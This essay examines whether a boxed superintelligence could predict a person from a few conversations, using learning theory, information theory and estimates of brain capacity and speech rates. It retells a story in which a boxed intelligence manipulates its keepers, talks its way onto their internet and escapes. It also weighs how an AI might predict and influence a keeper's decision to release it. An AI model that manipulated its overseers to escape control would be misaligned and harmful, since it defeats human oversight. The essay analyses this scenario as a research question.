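# Can a superintelligence predict a person from a few conversations? The limits that sample complexity sets

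## What is the claim, and which picture of a boxed AI does it dispute?

Sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. The term comes from machine learning theory, where the learner is usually a program. On 29 December 2024, the AI theorist Cole Wyeth applied it to the problem of predicting people in a short comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. He suggested that even a superintelligence would have trouble using a few conversations to predict what a person will say or do, because the conversations contain too little data about that person.

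A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that reasons far better than any human in nearly every field. In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good described something close to it, a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage. Good's definition is about reasoning, so a machine could satisfy it and still have no information about the person it is talking to. A boxed AI is in that position, since its only contact with the world is a narrow channel, usually a text conversation. The person who talks with it is the interlocutor.

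### What Wyeth wrote

Wyeth thinks of human minds as vast, closer to "little worlds of our own" than to clockwork toys. He therefore suspects that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict human "outputs" accurately from a few conversations, or even quite a few. The claim leaves open what a system could do with ten years of somebody's letters and messages. It also sets aside direct microscopic access to the brain, which would provide very different data.

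Wyeth added that, given the standard rhetoric about boxed AIs, the thought might have belonged on his earlier list of heresies, *Heresies in the Shadow of the Sequences*. The Sequences are a long series of essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that shaped much of LessWrong's thinking. The list includes the opinions that humans do not have utility functions, meaning consistent preferences over possible futures, and that the most intelligent agent a given computer can run would have source code indistinguishable from white noise. Wyeth says there that he is not trying to argue fully for any entry, and he gives even less support for the later remark about human minds. That remark drew two replies, one about simple processes that are hard to predict and one about whether a superintelligence would need an accurate model of anybody.

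Wyeth gives his wider view in another short comment, where he writes that Garry Kasparov would beat him at chess, but not if Kasparov began with half his pieces missing and Wyeth played carefully. He expects the first AI above human level to start at a similar disadvantage, massively outnumbered, running on human infrastructure, and with only crude, low-bandwidth means of acting on the physical world. Not knowing its opponent would be a further handicap. Wyeth also raises the objection that life offers a far richer choice of moves than chess, and that perhaps there are always a few winning moves that a clever enough mind could find. He calls himself highly uncertain.

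Wyeth has since changed his mind about the pace of AI progress. In 2026 he conceded a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about the length of task that AI systems can complete, and wrote that very short timelines now seemed to him more likely than not. This does not affect his claim about conversations, which assumes a superintelligence exists and concerns only what it could do with little data. He does not seem to have defended or withdrawn that claim. His nearest later work, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, proposes making AI safe by having it imitate one particular human faithfully. This is compatible with his suspicion about what an AI could learn from a handful of chats, because the AI in his plan would learn in a very carefully constructed environment.

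### The argument in five steps

Wyeth did not spell out an argument, so the steps below are a reconstruction of the one his sentence needs to count against the usual picture of a boxed AI.

1. What a person says and does depends on a great deal of detail peculiar to that person.
2. A few conversations carry only a little of this detail.
3. No learner, however intelligent, can get more from data than the data contain.
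4. So a superintelligence that has had only a few conversations with someone will predict that person inaccurately.
5. So accounts of boxed AI lose force wherever they assume accurate prediction of the interlocutor.

The limit on how much information the data contain is the only mathematical part of the argument. How much behaviour depends on individual detail, and how much of that detail conversation reveals, are empirical questions. The weakest step is the inference that predictions will be inaccurate, because a learner starts with knowledge of people in general, which might supply much of what the conversations lack. The conclusion about boxed AI also has a gap, since some accounts of boxed AI may need only rough predictions.

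### A bag of coins

A bag of biased coins can introduce the vocabulary. Three quarters of the coins land heads 90% of the time, and the rest land heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and asks a learner to predict its tosses.

Before the first toss, the learner believes the odds are three to one in favour of a heads-leaning coin. This belief is its prior. For people, the prior is what a learner believes about a person before seeing any data from that person. With the prior alone, the learner should guess heads every time, and over many draws it will be right in 70% of cases (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). That figure is the population baseline, the accuracy a predictor reaches by predicting for everyone what is most common in the population or group. Anyone who claims to have predicted an individual should first show that the prediction beats this baseline.

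A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as the result of tossing a fair coin. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

This gives exactly 1 bit for a fair toss and 0.81 bits for the kind of coin drawn from the bag, because the learner already considers one kind more likely. Seeing a toss reduces the learner's uncertainty about the coin's kind but doesn't remove it. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Between a single toss and the coin's kind it is 0.41 bits, about half of the original 0.81.

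Accuracy climbs quickly at first. A learner that has seen one toss predicts the next correctly 82% of the time, and one that has seen three does so about 88% of the time. Accuracy never passes 90%, because even someone who knows the coin's kind is wrong one time in ten.

Now suppose the task is to name the coin's kind correctly in at least 95% of draws. The best possible accuracy is 94.5% with two tosses and 97.2% with three, so the sample complexity is three tosses, however clever the learner is. Computational complexity, the amount of calculation a task needs, is a different obstacle. If the mint had stamped each coin's kind on its edge in a strong cipher, the learner would have all the data from the start and would only have to break the cipher. A superintelligence would have a real advantage there, but its intelligence can't make up for tosses that nobody has made.

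The same coin shows that a learner can predict some things much more accurately than others from the same knowledge. If the learner knows its coin leans heads, its best guess at the exact sequence of the next twenty tosses is twenty heads, which is right about 12% of the time. Its guess at the next single toss is right 90% of the time. If it predicts that 90% of the next thousand tosses will be heads, it will almost always be within three percentage points.

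With people, the counterparts are a person's exact words, their choice among a few options, and their general tendencies, such as caution or a weakness for flattery. Wyeth's word "outputs" fits exact words best, and his suspicion is most plausible for them. But a keeper deciding whether to let an AI out of its box has only two options, and the keeper's tendencies might matter most to an AI trying to influence that decision. Evidence that a machine fails to predict one of these is weak evidence that it fails to predict the others.

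### *That Alien Message*

Wyeth did not name anyone when he complained of the standard rhetoric. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a fair representative of it, a short story in which humanity itself plays the boxed superintelligence. (Yudkowsky is also known for the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person, as the AI, tries to talk another into releasing it.)

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by present standards. One night stars begin to change brightness, one star per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes form a message when read as ones and zeros. It stops after about a month and a half, at 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

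The receivers infer a surprising amount from the message. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits differ in only a few places, and the pattern roughly repeats from the 16,385th bit, which suggests a grid with rows of 512 groups. Fewer bits change along the rows than between them, which would be unexpected for a flat picture on a symmetrical grid. After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one sort and two of another. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a rule that updates a grid of cells step by step. To avoid fooling themselves, the receivers show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and score the students' models on the other 224.

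Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories, and physicists start to work out the other universe's laws of motion. They have to make a major correction after the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Much later the grids show tentacled creatures trying to teach their audience the sign for "rock", and humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation run by beings who are not very bright. Its evolutionary psychologists study the aliens and plan how to persuade them "to let us out of the box". Within three alien days, humanity talks its way onto the aliens' internet, tricks someone into mixing vials that arrive by post, and obtains its own nanotechnology.

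Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using the evidence of his senses efficiently. He complains that when people hear there is a limit to what one can deduce from finite data, they assume the limit must be near human performance.

Yudkowsky accepts the limit. He says that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with. His standard for perfect use of evidence is Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all as data come in. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the most data-efficient predictor on average over all computable environments, and adds that AIXI, the ideal agent built on it,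 is not computable. Wyeth, whose own field is AIXI, can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that no learner gets more from data than the data contain, but they disagree about how much a small sample contains. Being the best predictor on average is compatible with Wyeth's view, because a predictor that does best across all computable environments may still do badly on one complicated person it has met twice.

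Chaos, the sensitivity of some systems to differences too small to measure, sets a similar limit. According to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, but it could not recover the information that chaos has made unpredictable. Sample complexity is a milder obstacle, because more conversations would provide more data if the person were willing to have them.

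The story is weaker evidence about reading strangers than it looks, because Yudkowsky made up the aliens and decided that the persuasion would work. He also gave the humans far more data than a few typed conversations would provide. They take thirty alien minutes to learn the aliens' psychology and get internet access. Three alien days equal half a billion human years, so those minutes last about three and a half million years. If grids kept arriving every ten years, the humans received about 350,000 of them in that time, or more than a trillion bits of moving pictures. Their psychologists also start by working out a species' general tendencies, not those of a particular individual.

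### One frame of a falling apple

The most disputed passage of *That Alien Message* on LessWrong is about physics. Yudkowsky wrote that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and be considering it as a hypothesis, though perhaps still favoring Newton's mechanics. He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. Readers have tended to remember a stronger claim, that a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from a single frame, and much of the dispute has been about that version.

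The best defence of it begins with steps that a patient programmer could take. Raw image data almost repeat after each row, which reveals the grid. The first million hypotheses would surely include the idea that the grid is a flat projection of three-dimensional shapes, and a program that draws such projections needs geometry and linear algebra but no physics. A lit red ball above a green plane then describes the picture in fewer bits than a flat red disc with peculiar shading. Another defender estimated that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte as a program, while images supply a couple of megabytes. On this view, there is plenty of data and only computing power is scarce.

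The blogger titotal, who has a background in computational physics, disputed Yudkowsky's passage in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), arguing that three webcam frames would be too few to deduce either Einstein's theory or Newton's. Some critics focus on the computation required. One calculated that if every atom in the universe tested a program each nanosecond for 100 billion years, the search would exhaust only programs up to about 45 bytes, and that even a very compact program for drawing three-dimensional scenes takes 64. This calculation assumes a blind search, but a superintelligence would presumably look first among mathematically elegant structures.

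The objection from simplicity is harder to answer. Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write than Einstein's equations, and at a webcam's resolution both theories predict the same motion for a falling apple. The video is therefore no evidence for one over the other, so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses will keep Newton's law however much video it sees.

This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's actual claim, which was only that general relativity would be on the list. But being on the list is of little use for prediction. A superintelligence's hypotheses may well include a perfect description of the person it is talking to, along with billions of others that fit the same few conversations but give different predictions of what that person will do next. The superintelligence needs more data to choose between them.

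In a later post, titotal pointed out that the argument about webcam frames matters only for certain kinds of boxed AI, because any system that can read the internet can look up general relativity. Such a system can also look up much of what is known about people in general, but it can't look up most individuals, so the comparison between physics and people starts to fail. A law of physics is short, and every falling object is evidence about the same law. Half a megabyte of data may be ample for learning something that fits into less than a kilobyte. Whether a few conversations are ample for learning about a person depends on how long the description of that person is, leaving out everything that people have in common.

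## How much data does any learner need, however intelligent?

Learning theory relates the length of a description to the number of examples needed to learn it. Suppose a learner wants to predict how someone will answer yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a fixed source. The learner starts with a finite set H of hypotheses, which are rules that give an answer to every question, and one of them is exactly right. It hears the person answer m questions, discards every hypothesis that gets at least one wrong, and predicts with any hypothesis that remains.

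The risk is that a bad hypothesis survives by luck. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions. It survives m questions with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the learner will accept, and solving for m gives

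m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

That many examples suffice for an error rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. For 10% error and 95% confidence, the learner needs about 169 examples if it has 2²⁰ hypotheses (roughly a million), and about 6,960 if it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The second set is 2⁹⁸⁰ times as large as the first but requires only about 41 times as many examples, because each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis adds about seven examples.

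### From what suffices to what is necessary

This formula can't support Wyeth's claim by itself, because it shows only that a certain number of examples is enough, and sometimes far fewer will do. Suppose every question is whether the person would lend a friend some amount of money, and the person says yes up to a certain limit. The learner predicts yes only up to the largest amount the person has agreed to so far, so it errs only on amounts between that one and the true limit. These make up more than 10% of questions only if no question so far has fallen in the 10% just below the limit. The chance that 29 questions in a row all fall outside that 10% is under 5%. So 29 examples are enough, even if there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible limits.

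Calculating the minimum data that any learner needs requires a better measure than the number of hypotheses. The usual one is the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of questions for which the hypotheses include every possible pattern of answers. If each hypothesis is a limit on how much a person will lend, the VC dimension is 1, because no limit makes the person refuse a small loan and agree to a larger one. If the hypotheses include every combination of yes-or-no answers to a thousand unrelated questions, the VC dimension is 1,000.

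Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives the lower bound. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard of success used here.) If the VC dimension is d, ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100, then every learner needs at least

max{ (d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) }

examples. With d = 1,000, 10% error and 99% confidence, that makes 313. The earlier formula gives just under 6,980 for the same case, so the true requirement lies somewhere between. Hanneke also found an algorithm, a majority vote among classifiers that learn from overlapping parts of the data, whose requirement matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In the worst case, then, a superintelligence could improve on a known algorithm by a constant factor and no more.

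The proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a worst case in which one question comes up most of the time and many rare ones share the rest. For a target error of 10%, the common question comes up 60% of the time, and if there are a thousand rare questions, each comes up once in 2,500. The person's answers to the rare questions are unrelated, so thinking harder about the answers it has heard doesn't help a learner predict the others, and it can only guess. To get its error down to 10%, it must hear about half of the thousand answers, which takes about 1,730 examples.

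All this assumes that one of the hypotheses is exactly right, which is optimistic when the subject is a person. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) explain that a learner needs on the order of d/ε examples if a hypothesis is exactly right. If none is, and the learner aims only to come within ε of the best one, it can need on the order of d/ε². When ε is 10%, that is up to ten times as many. They also study a middle case, in which a question always gets the same answer but no hypothesis fits the whole pattern. A learner can then do better by memorising the answers it has heard, which leaves only new questions difficult. For some sets of hypotheses, this removes the extra factor of 1/ε.

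### Counting bits

Fano's inequality, from information theory, sets a limit in terms of information rather than the number of examples. Suppose there are M equally likely types of person, and a learner uses its data to guess a person's type, with probability p of being wrong. Given M and p, the inequality gives the minimum information the guess must carry about the true type.

Imagine that somebody who knows the guess wants to find out the true type, and first asks whether the guess is right. The answer is worth at most 1 bit. With probability p the guess is wrong, and it then takes at most log₂ M further bits to settle which of the other types is the true one. The uncertainty that remains after the guess is therefore at most 1 + p log₂ M bits. Before the guess it was log₂ M. The difference is the mutual information between the true type V and the guess V̂:

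I(V; V̂) ≥ (1 − p) log₂ M − 1.

For M = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and p = 0.1, that comes to 899 bits.

The guess is computed from the data, so it can't carry more information about the type than the data do. If Y stands for the data, I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; Y). This is the data-processing inequality, the exact form of the third step in the argument, and it holds for any method of turning data into guesses. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) applies it to yes-or-no observations. Each carries at most 1 bit, so the learner in the example needs at least 899 of them. Choosing each question based on the previous answers doesn't reduce this minimum, because each answer still carries at most 1 bit.

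### An ideal predictor and a complicated person

Both limits assume a fixed list of hypotheses or types. Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis, but its performance still depends on K, the length in bits of the shortest program for whatever it is predicting. It gives that program a starting weight of about 2^(−K).

Suppose first that a person's answers follow a program K bits long, with no randomness. The predictor always gives the whole run of answers a probability of at least 2^(−K), because the correct program accounts for all of them. Each wrong guess at least halves the probability of the run, because the predictor gave the true answer a probability of at most one half. The predictor can therefore make no more than about K mistakes, however many answers it predicts. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* uses this halving to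 explain why the bound is so strong.

If chance plays a part, the relevant error is the gap between the predicted probability of a yes and the true one. Solomonoff's bound is that the squares of these gaps, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K,

or about 0.35K, plus a constant that depends on the programming language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) has ln 2 in place of ln 2 / 2 because it adds the errors for both possible answers. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347. For a million bits it is about 347,000.

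The total error of Solomonoff's predictor is finite, and its probabilities converge on the true ones however complicated the person is, provided that some program describes the person. But if the shortest such program is a million bits long, the predictor can make a great many errors, and they may all come early. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and then repeats the same sequence forever. The shortest program that produces this is about 1,000 bits long, because it has to contain the sequence. Solomonoff's predictor will get about half of the first 1,000 tosses wrong, as any other predictor would, and almost none after that.

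Some prediction errors come from chance, and no amount of behavioural data removes them. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares Solomonoff's predictor with one that knows the true probabilities from the start. The informed predictor's mistakes are this irreducible error. Solomonoff's predictor makes further mistakes because it is still learning, and more data about the person would remove this data-limited error. The further mistakes grow only in proportion to the square root of the informed predictor's mistakes, so if the informed predictor made four times as many mistakes, the further mistakes would roughly double.

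No machine can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and an approximation can lose its guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a predictor can come arbitrarily close to the ideal on average and still make a total squared error that grows exponentially with K. The proof takes histories to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability and replaces its forecasts there with fifty-fifty guesses. This has almost no effect on average performance. But in a world where one of those histories is certain to happen, the altered predictor can only guess wherever a forecast was replaced. This contrived case doesn't show that real systems fail this way, but it does mean that excellent average performance guarantees little about one very unusual person.

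### What greater intelligence can improve

The bounds ignore limits on computation. A real learner can't check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses one at a time. Much of the potential benefit of more intelligence is therefore in getting closer to the best predictions the data allow.

A superintelligence could also find better hypotheses. Suppose it hypothesizes that a person's answers to a thousand questions all follow from ten yes-or-no traits. It then has 2¹⁰ hypotheses to consider instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and about 100 examples are enough for 10% error at 95% confidence, compared with 6,960 under the first formula. This works only if the person's answers do follow from those ten traits.

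Choosing questions well can reduce the data needed even more. In the lending example, random questions need almost 3,000 answers to bring the error down to 0.1% with 95% confidence. A learner that always asks about the amount in the middle of the remaining range needs ten. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* mentions such exponential savings as a possible explanation for why children learn from so little, but observes that what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative. A superintelligence would presumably choose better, but ten well-chosen answers still carry at most 10 bits, which is enough only because a lending limit is so simple.

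A learner can also start with a better prior, such as one based on what it knows about other people. These improvements help the learner use more of the information in a given set of data, or reduce how much information it needs, but they don't change I(V; Y), the amount of information in that data.

Sebastian Benthall made a similar division in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), years before Wyeth's comment. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might do so explosively fast. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the system's resistance to being improved. If effort grows with intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that if resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is no faster than linear. So he asked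 how strongly one essential skill, prediction, resists improvement. He regarded even social manipulation, one of the powers Bostrom feared, as partly a matter of predicting people.

He modelled the predictor as a system that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and listed four ways its predictions could improve. It could compute the update more accurately, until the computation was exact. It could compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without using data. Finally, it could get better data. This is the only improvement without a limit, but a system can't get data just by rewriting itself. It has to interact with whatever it is predicting. More data may still not help, since a biased sample can make predictions worse.

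The part about priors is true of the beliefs a system has before it has seen any data. It's misleading about people, because a system's beliefs about a stranger can rest on data about everyone else, and a more intelligent system might learn much more from those data. Yudkowsky's objection that a limit need not be near human performance also applies to Benthall's ceilings. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes the same point about forecasts of the weather and of human societies. The objection is a good answer to Benthall's conclusion that worry about an intelligence explosion is misplaced, and Benthall conceded that his argument was not decisive. Wyeth needs a much weaker conclusion from that argument. Once the data about a person are fixed, self-improvement at some point stops improving predictions of that person, though where that point lies is a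 separate question.

### How far present systems fall short

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so nobody can directly measure how far today's AI systems are from it. The usual comparison is with people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) before adulthood, whereas the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. By his figures, the models get at least 50,000 times as much text, and perhaps a million times.

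Patel doesn't think evolution can explain this. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a trained model. He also doesn't think bigger models would solve the problem. According to a well-known formula that relates a model's performance to its size and training data, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to do equally well.

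A 2026 essay on LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that most of these comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how the world works. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) showing that much of people's speed at a simple video game comes from what they already know. When the researchers disguised the game's objects so that players could no longer tell a ladder from a wall by looking, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty.

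The essay accepts that current methods waste data. Training on the same text four times can be almost as good as training once on four times as much text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on related ones, and got up to about 60% of the benefit of having twenty times as much original text. Both results mean that ordinary training leaves useful information in the data. Recovering it usually takes more computation. EfficientZero V2, a program that simulates possible moves in a learned model of the game, beat the human average on a set of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. However, it beat the human score in only 15 of them, and it did worst in those that require long exploration with few rewards.

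The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that part of the gap is real, because no existing algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and text and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He seems to be right, but driving is a difficult physical skill. Getting to know someone through conversation is more like another case in the essay, in which a trained language model picks up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. The model has already learned about language and the world from trillions of tokens, so Patel's ratio does not imply that it would need a million conversations to learn what a friend could learn from one.

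So a current model's failure to predict someone is poor evidence for Wyeth's claim, because the conversations may have contained the information and the model missed it. Better learners would miss less, but they would still need 899 bits to solve the problem with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely types.

### Predicting without identifying

The 899-bit figure and the VC bound both rest on assumptions that may not hold for a superintelligence. The 899-bit figure assumes that every type is equally likely. If some types are much more common than others, the learner begins with less uncertainty, which depends on the entropy of its prior rather than the number of conceivable types. The VC bound assumes that the learner must succeed with every person its hypotheses allow, whatever questions come up. A system that only has to predict one actual person may have an easier task.

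The learner also only needs to guess a type close enough to the person's. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for such guesses. If at most N of the M types count as close enough to any guess, log₂ M in the bound becomes log₂(M/N). With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ types, of which 2⁹⁰⁰ are close enough, the minimum information needed for 10% error drops from 899 bits to 89.

The thousand unrelated answers are much easier to predict with a different mix of questions. Suppose ten of the thousand questions make up 90% of those that come up, and the other 990 make up the remaining 10%. A learner that knows the ten common answers and guesses the rest will be right 95% of the time, and 50 random examples are enough to get it almost that far. It then knows only 10 bits out of 1,000 and has essentially no chance of identifying the person's type. With the earlier mix, in which a thousand rare questions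 made up 40% of those that came up, a learner would be right about 80% of the time after 50 examples.

The answer to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a keeper will open the box, contains at most 1 bit of information, but the learner needs evidence that bears on that answer. If the keeper's decision were unrelated to everything else about the keeper, even 999 other answers would leave the prediction no better than a guess. A handful might be enough if the decision depended on a trait that also shaped many of the keeper's other answers.

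## How much about a person does a conversation reveal?

The reconstructed argument began with two empirical claims, that behaviour depends on many details specific to the person and that a few conversations reveal only a few of them. Researchers have estimated how much information a brain holds and how fast people convey information. These estimates measure very different things, so the ratio between them needs careful interpretation.

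### The size of a mind

One approach is to count synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and multiply by the information each can store. Experience changes the strength of a synapse, and stronger synapses are larger. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured how precisely a brain sets synapse size. In electron microscope images of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, they compared pairs of synapses that connect the same nerve fibre to the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history, so any difference in their size reflects how imprecisely the brain sets it. In 17 pairs from three rats, size typically varied by about 8% within a pair, while synapses across the tissue varied by a factor of 60. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, so each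 synapse can store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, round this up to 5 bits, multiply it by 10¹⁴ synapses, and get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits for a human brain. They consider the result a vast overestimate because it treats every combination of connections as a viable brain. The number of synapses is also uncertain. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, cites estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, still had to allow for wide variation in the published counts.

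A synapse's exact size may also have little to do with what the animal has learned. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that the size of certain synapses in the visual cortex of mice combines a two-valued part with a finer gradation. Two synapses that connect the same pair of cells tend to match in the two-valued part but not in the gradation, which may be mostly spontaneous fluctuation. If so, learning accounts for closer to 1 bit than 4.7 at those synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes what a network can store and retrieve from what an ideal observer with direct access to the synapses could read, which is everything their possible states encode. An AI that only talks to a person has no such access, so only the retrievable information is relevant to it.

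Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used people's performance on memory tests to estimate how much they remember. As Merkle describes it, Landauer drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and then took tests minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could be detected. Comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material gave an estimate of how much came from memory rather than good guessing. People retained almost 2 bits per second of study, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that comes to roughly 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. The estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it omits physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

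Zheng and Meister get a higher limit by adding up all the information that could have gone into a person. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, and the genome could supply at most another 6 × 10⁹.

Even the lowest of these figures is a million times the 1,000 bits in the example with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ types of person, so Wyeth's "little worlds" seems a fair description. But the first step of the argument is about detail unique to one person, and Landauer's billion bits include words, facts and songs that millions of other people know. They also include much that never affects what the person does.

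### How fast people give information

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speech carries about 39 bits a second on average across 17 languages. This rate is the number of bits per syllable, which ranges from 5 to 8 depending on the language, multiplied by the number of syllables a second. It is nearly the same across languages because people speak more slowly in languages whose syllables carry more information (the French research organisation CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*).

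Zheng and Meister point out that 39 bits a second is too high, because the calculation leaves in much of the redundancy of language. Halfway through an English sentence, a reader can guess many of the remaining letters, and each new character adds only about 1 bit on average. At 160 words a minute and five characters a word, that makes 13 bits a second. An expert typist produces 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister find rates of the same order in activities such as memorising a pack of cards and playing the video game StarCraft, and they estimate that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits a second.

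This rate includes only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist who presses a key slightly harder or blinks between keystrokes. Neither changes the text, so neither counts. But such details might be informative to somebody studying the typist. A long pause before "yes" can reveal more than the word does. An AI on a text channel misses most of these details, and perhaps sees only how long each message took to arrive.

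### Five conversations

Suppose an AI has five one-hour conversations with a person who speaks half the time, for a total of 9,000 seconds of speech. At 39 bits a second, the words contain at most about 350,000 bits, or 0.035% of Landauer's figure. At 13 bits a second, they contain 117,000 bits. If the person typed for those 9,000 seconds instead, the total would be about 90,000 bits, even at an expert's speed.

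The ratio of 0.035% depends too heavily on its denominator to settle the second step in Wyeth's favour. The same 350,000 bits are about 0.001% of Zheng and Meister's limit on what a person can take in and inherit, and 0.00000007% of their synapse-based figure. Because the ratio changes by a factor of 500,000 with the choice of denominator, it is a poor measure of how predictable somebody is, and can make them seem either more or less predictable than they are.

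It exaggerates what the AI learns, because most of the 350,000 bits concern the language and the topic. If V is the kind of person speaking and Y is what they say, the information about the speaker is

I(V; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | V).

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain for a listener who already knew everything about the speaker. Most of the words would still surprise such a listener, since even a close friend can't guess what happened at the office that day. If complete knowledge of the speaker removed a tenth of the uncertainty, 11,700 of the 117,000 bits would be about the speaker, and if it removed a hundredth, 1,170 would be. These fractions are invented, and the true one must depend heavily on the subject, since somebody dictating a recipe reveals less about themselves than somebody explaining why they left a marriage.

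The ratio also overstates the AI's difficulty, because most of what a mind contains is irrelevant to any given prediction. An AI predicting whether a keeper will open the box doesn't need the keeper's memory of their childhood street. At roughly one bit per character, the sentence "I'm a vegetarian" carries about 16 bits, and it helps to predict thousands of meals. Five hours of talk about football might carry 100,000 bits without revealing that the speaker is a vegetarian.

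So the second step is true of a mind as a whole, but it may not be true of the small part that a particular prediction depends on. Whether a few conversations reveal that part depends on what the AI asks.

### Choosing what to ask

The answer to a yes-or-no question can give a full bit of information and still be useless for the prediction the questioner wants to make.

Suppose a questioner wants to know whether someone bends rules for a good cause, and thinks the odds are even. Asking whether the person was born on an even-numbered day gives almost exactly 1 bit of information, but none of it is about rules. The questioner could instead ask whether an employer ever fired them for breaking a rule on principle. If 20% of rule-benders would say yes and nobody else would, a yes settles the matter, but it is unlikely, so the expected gain is only 0.11 bits. A good questioner would choose a more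 ordinary question to which 90% of rule-benders and 10% of other people would say yes, because its expected gain is 0.53 bits.

The general rule is to pick the question with the highest expected mutual information between its answer and the target. If Z is the target and x is a possible question, its expected information gain is

EIG(x) = H(Z | answers so far) − E[H(Z | answers so far and the answer to x)],

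where E stands for the average over the answers the person might give.

Psychologists can shorten questionnaires with computerised adaptive testing. *From Development to Validation* describes how the computer picks a question to suit its current estimate of a person's level on some trait, updates the estimate after each answer, and stops when the estimate is accurate enough. *Applying Computerized Adaptive Testing to the Negative Acts Questionnaire-Revised* compares fixed and adaptive versions of a questionnaire about workplace bullying. The fixed version asked each of 300 nurses all 22 questions. The adaptive version needed 14.97 on average, 32% fewer, and the nurses' scores did not differ significantly between the two versions.

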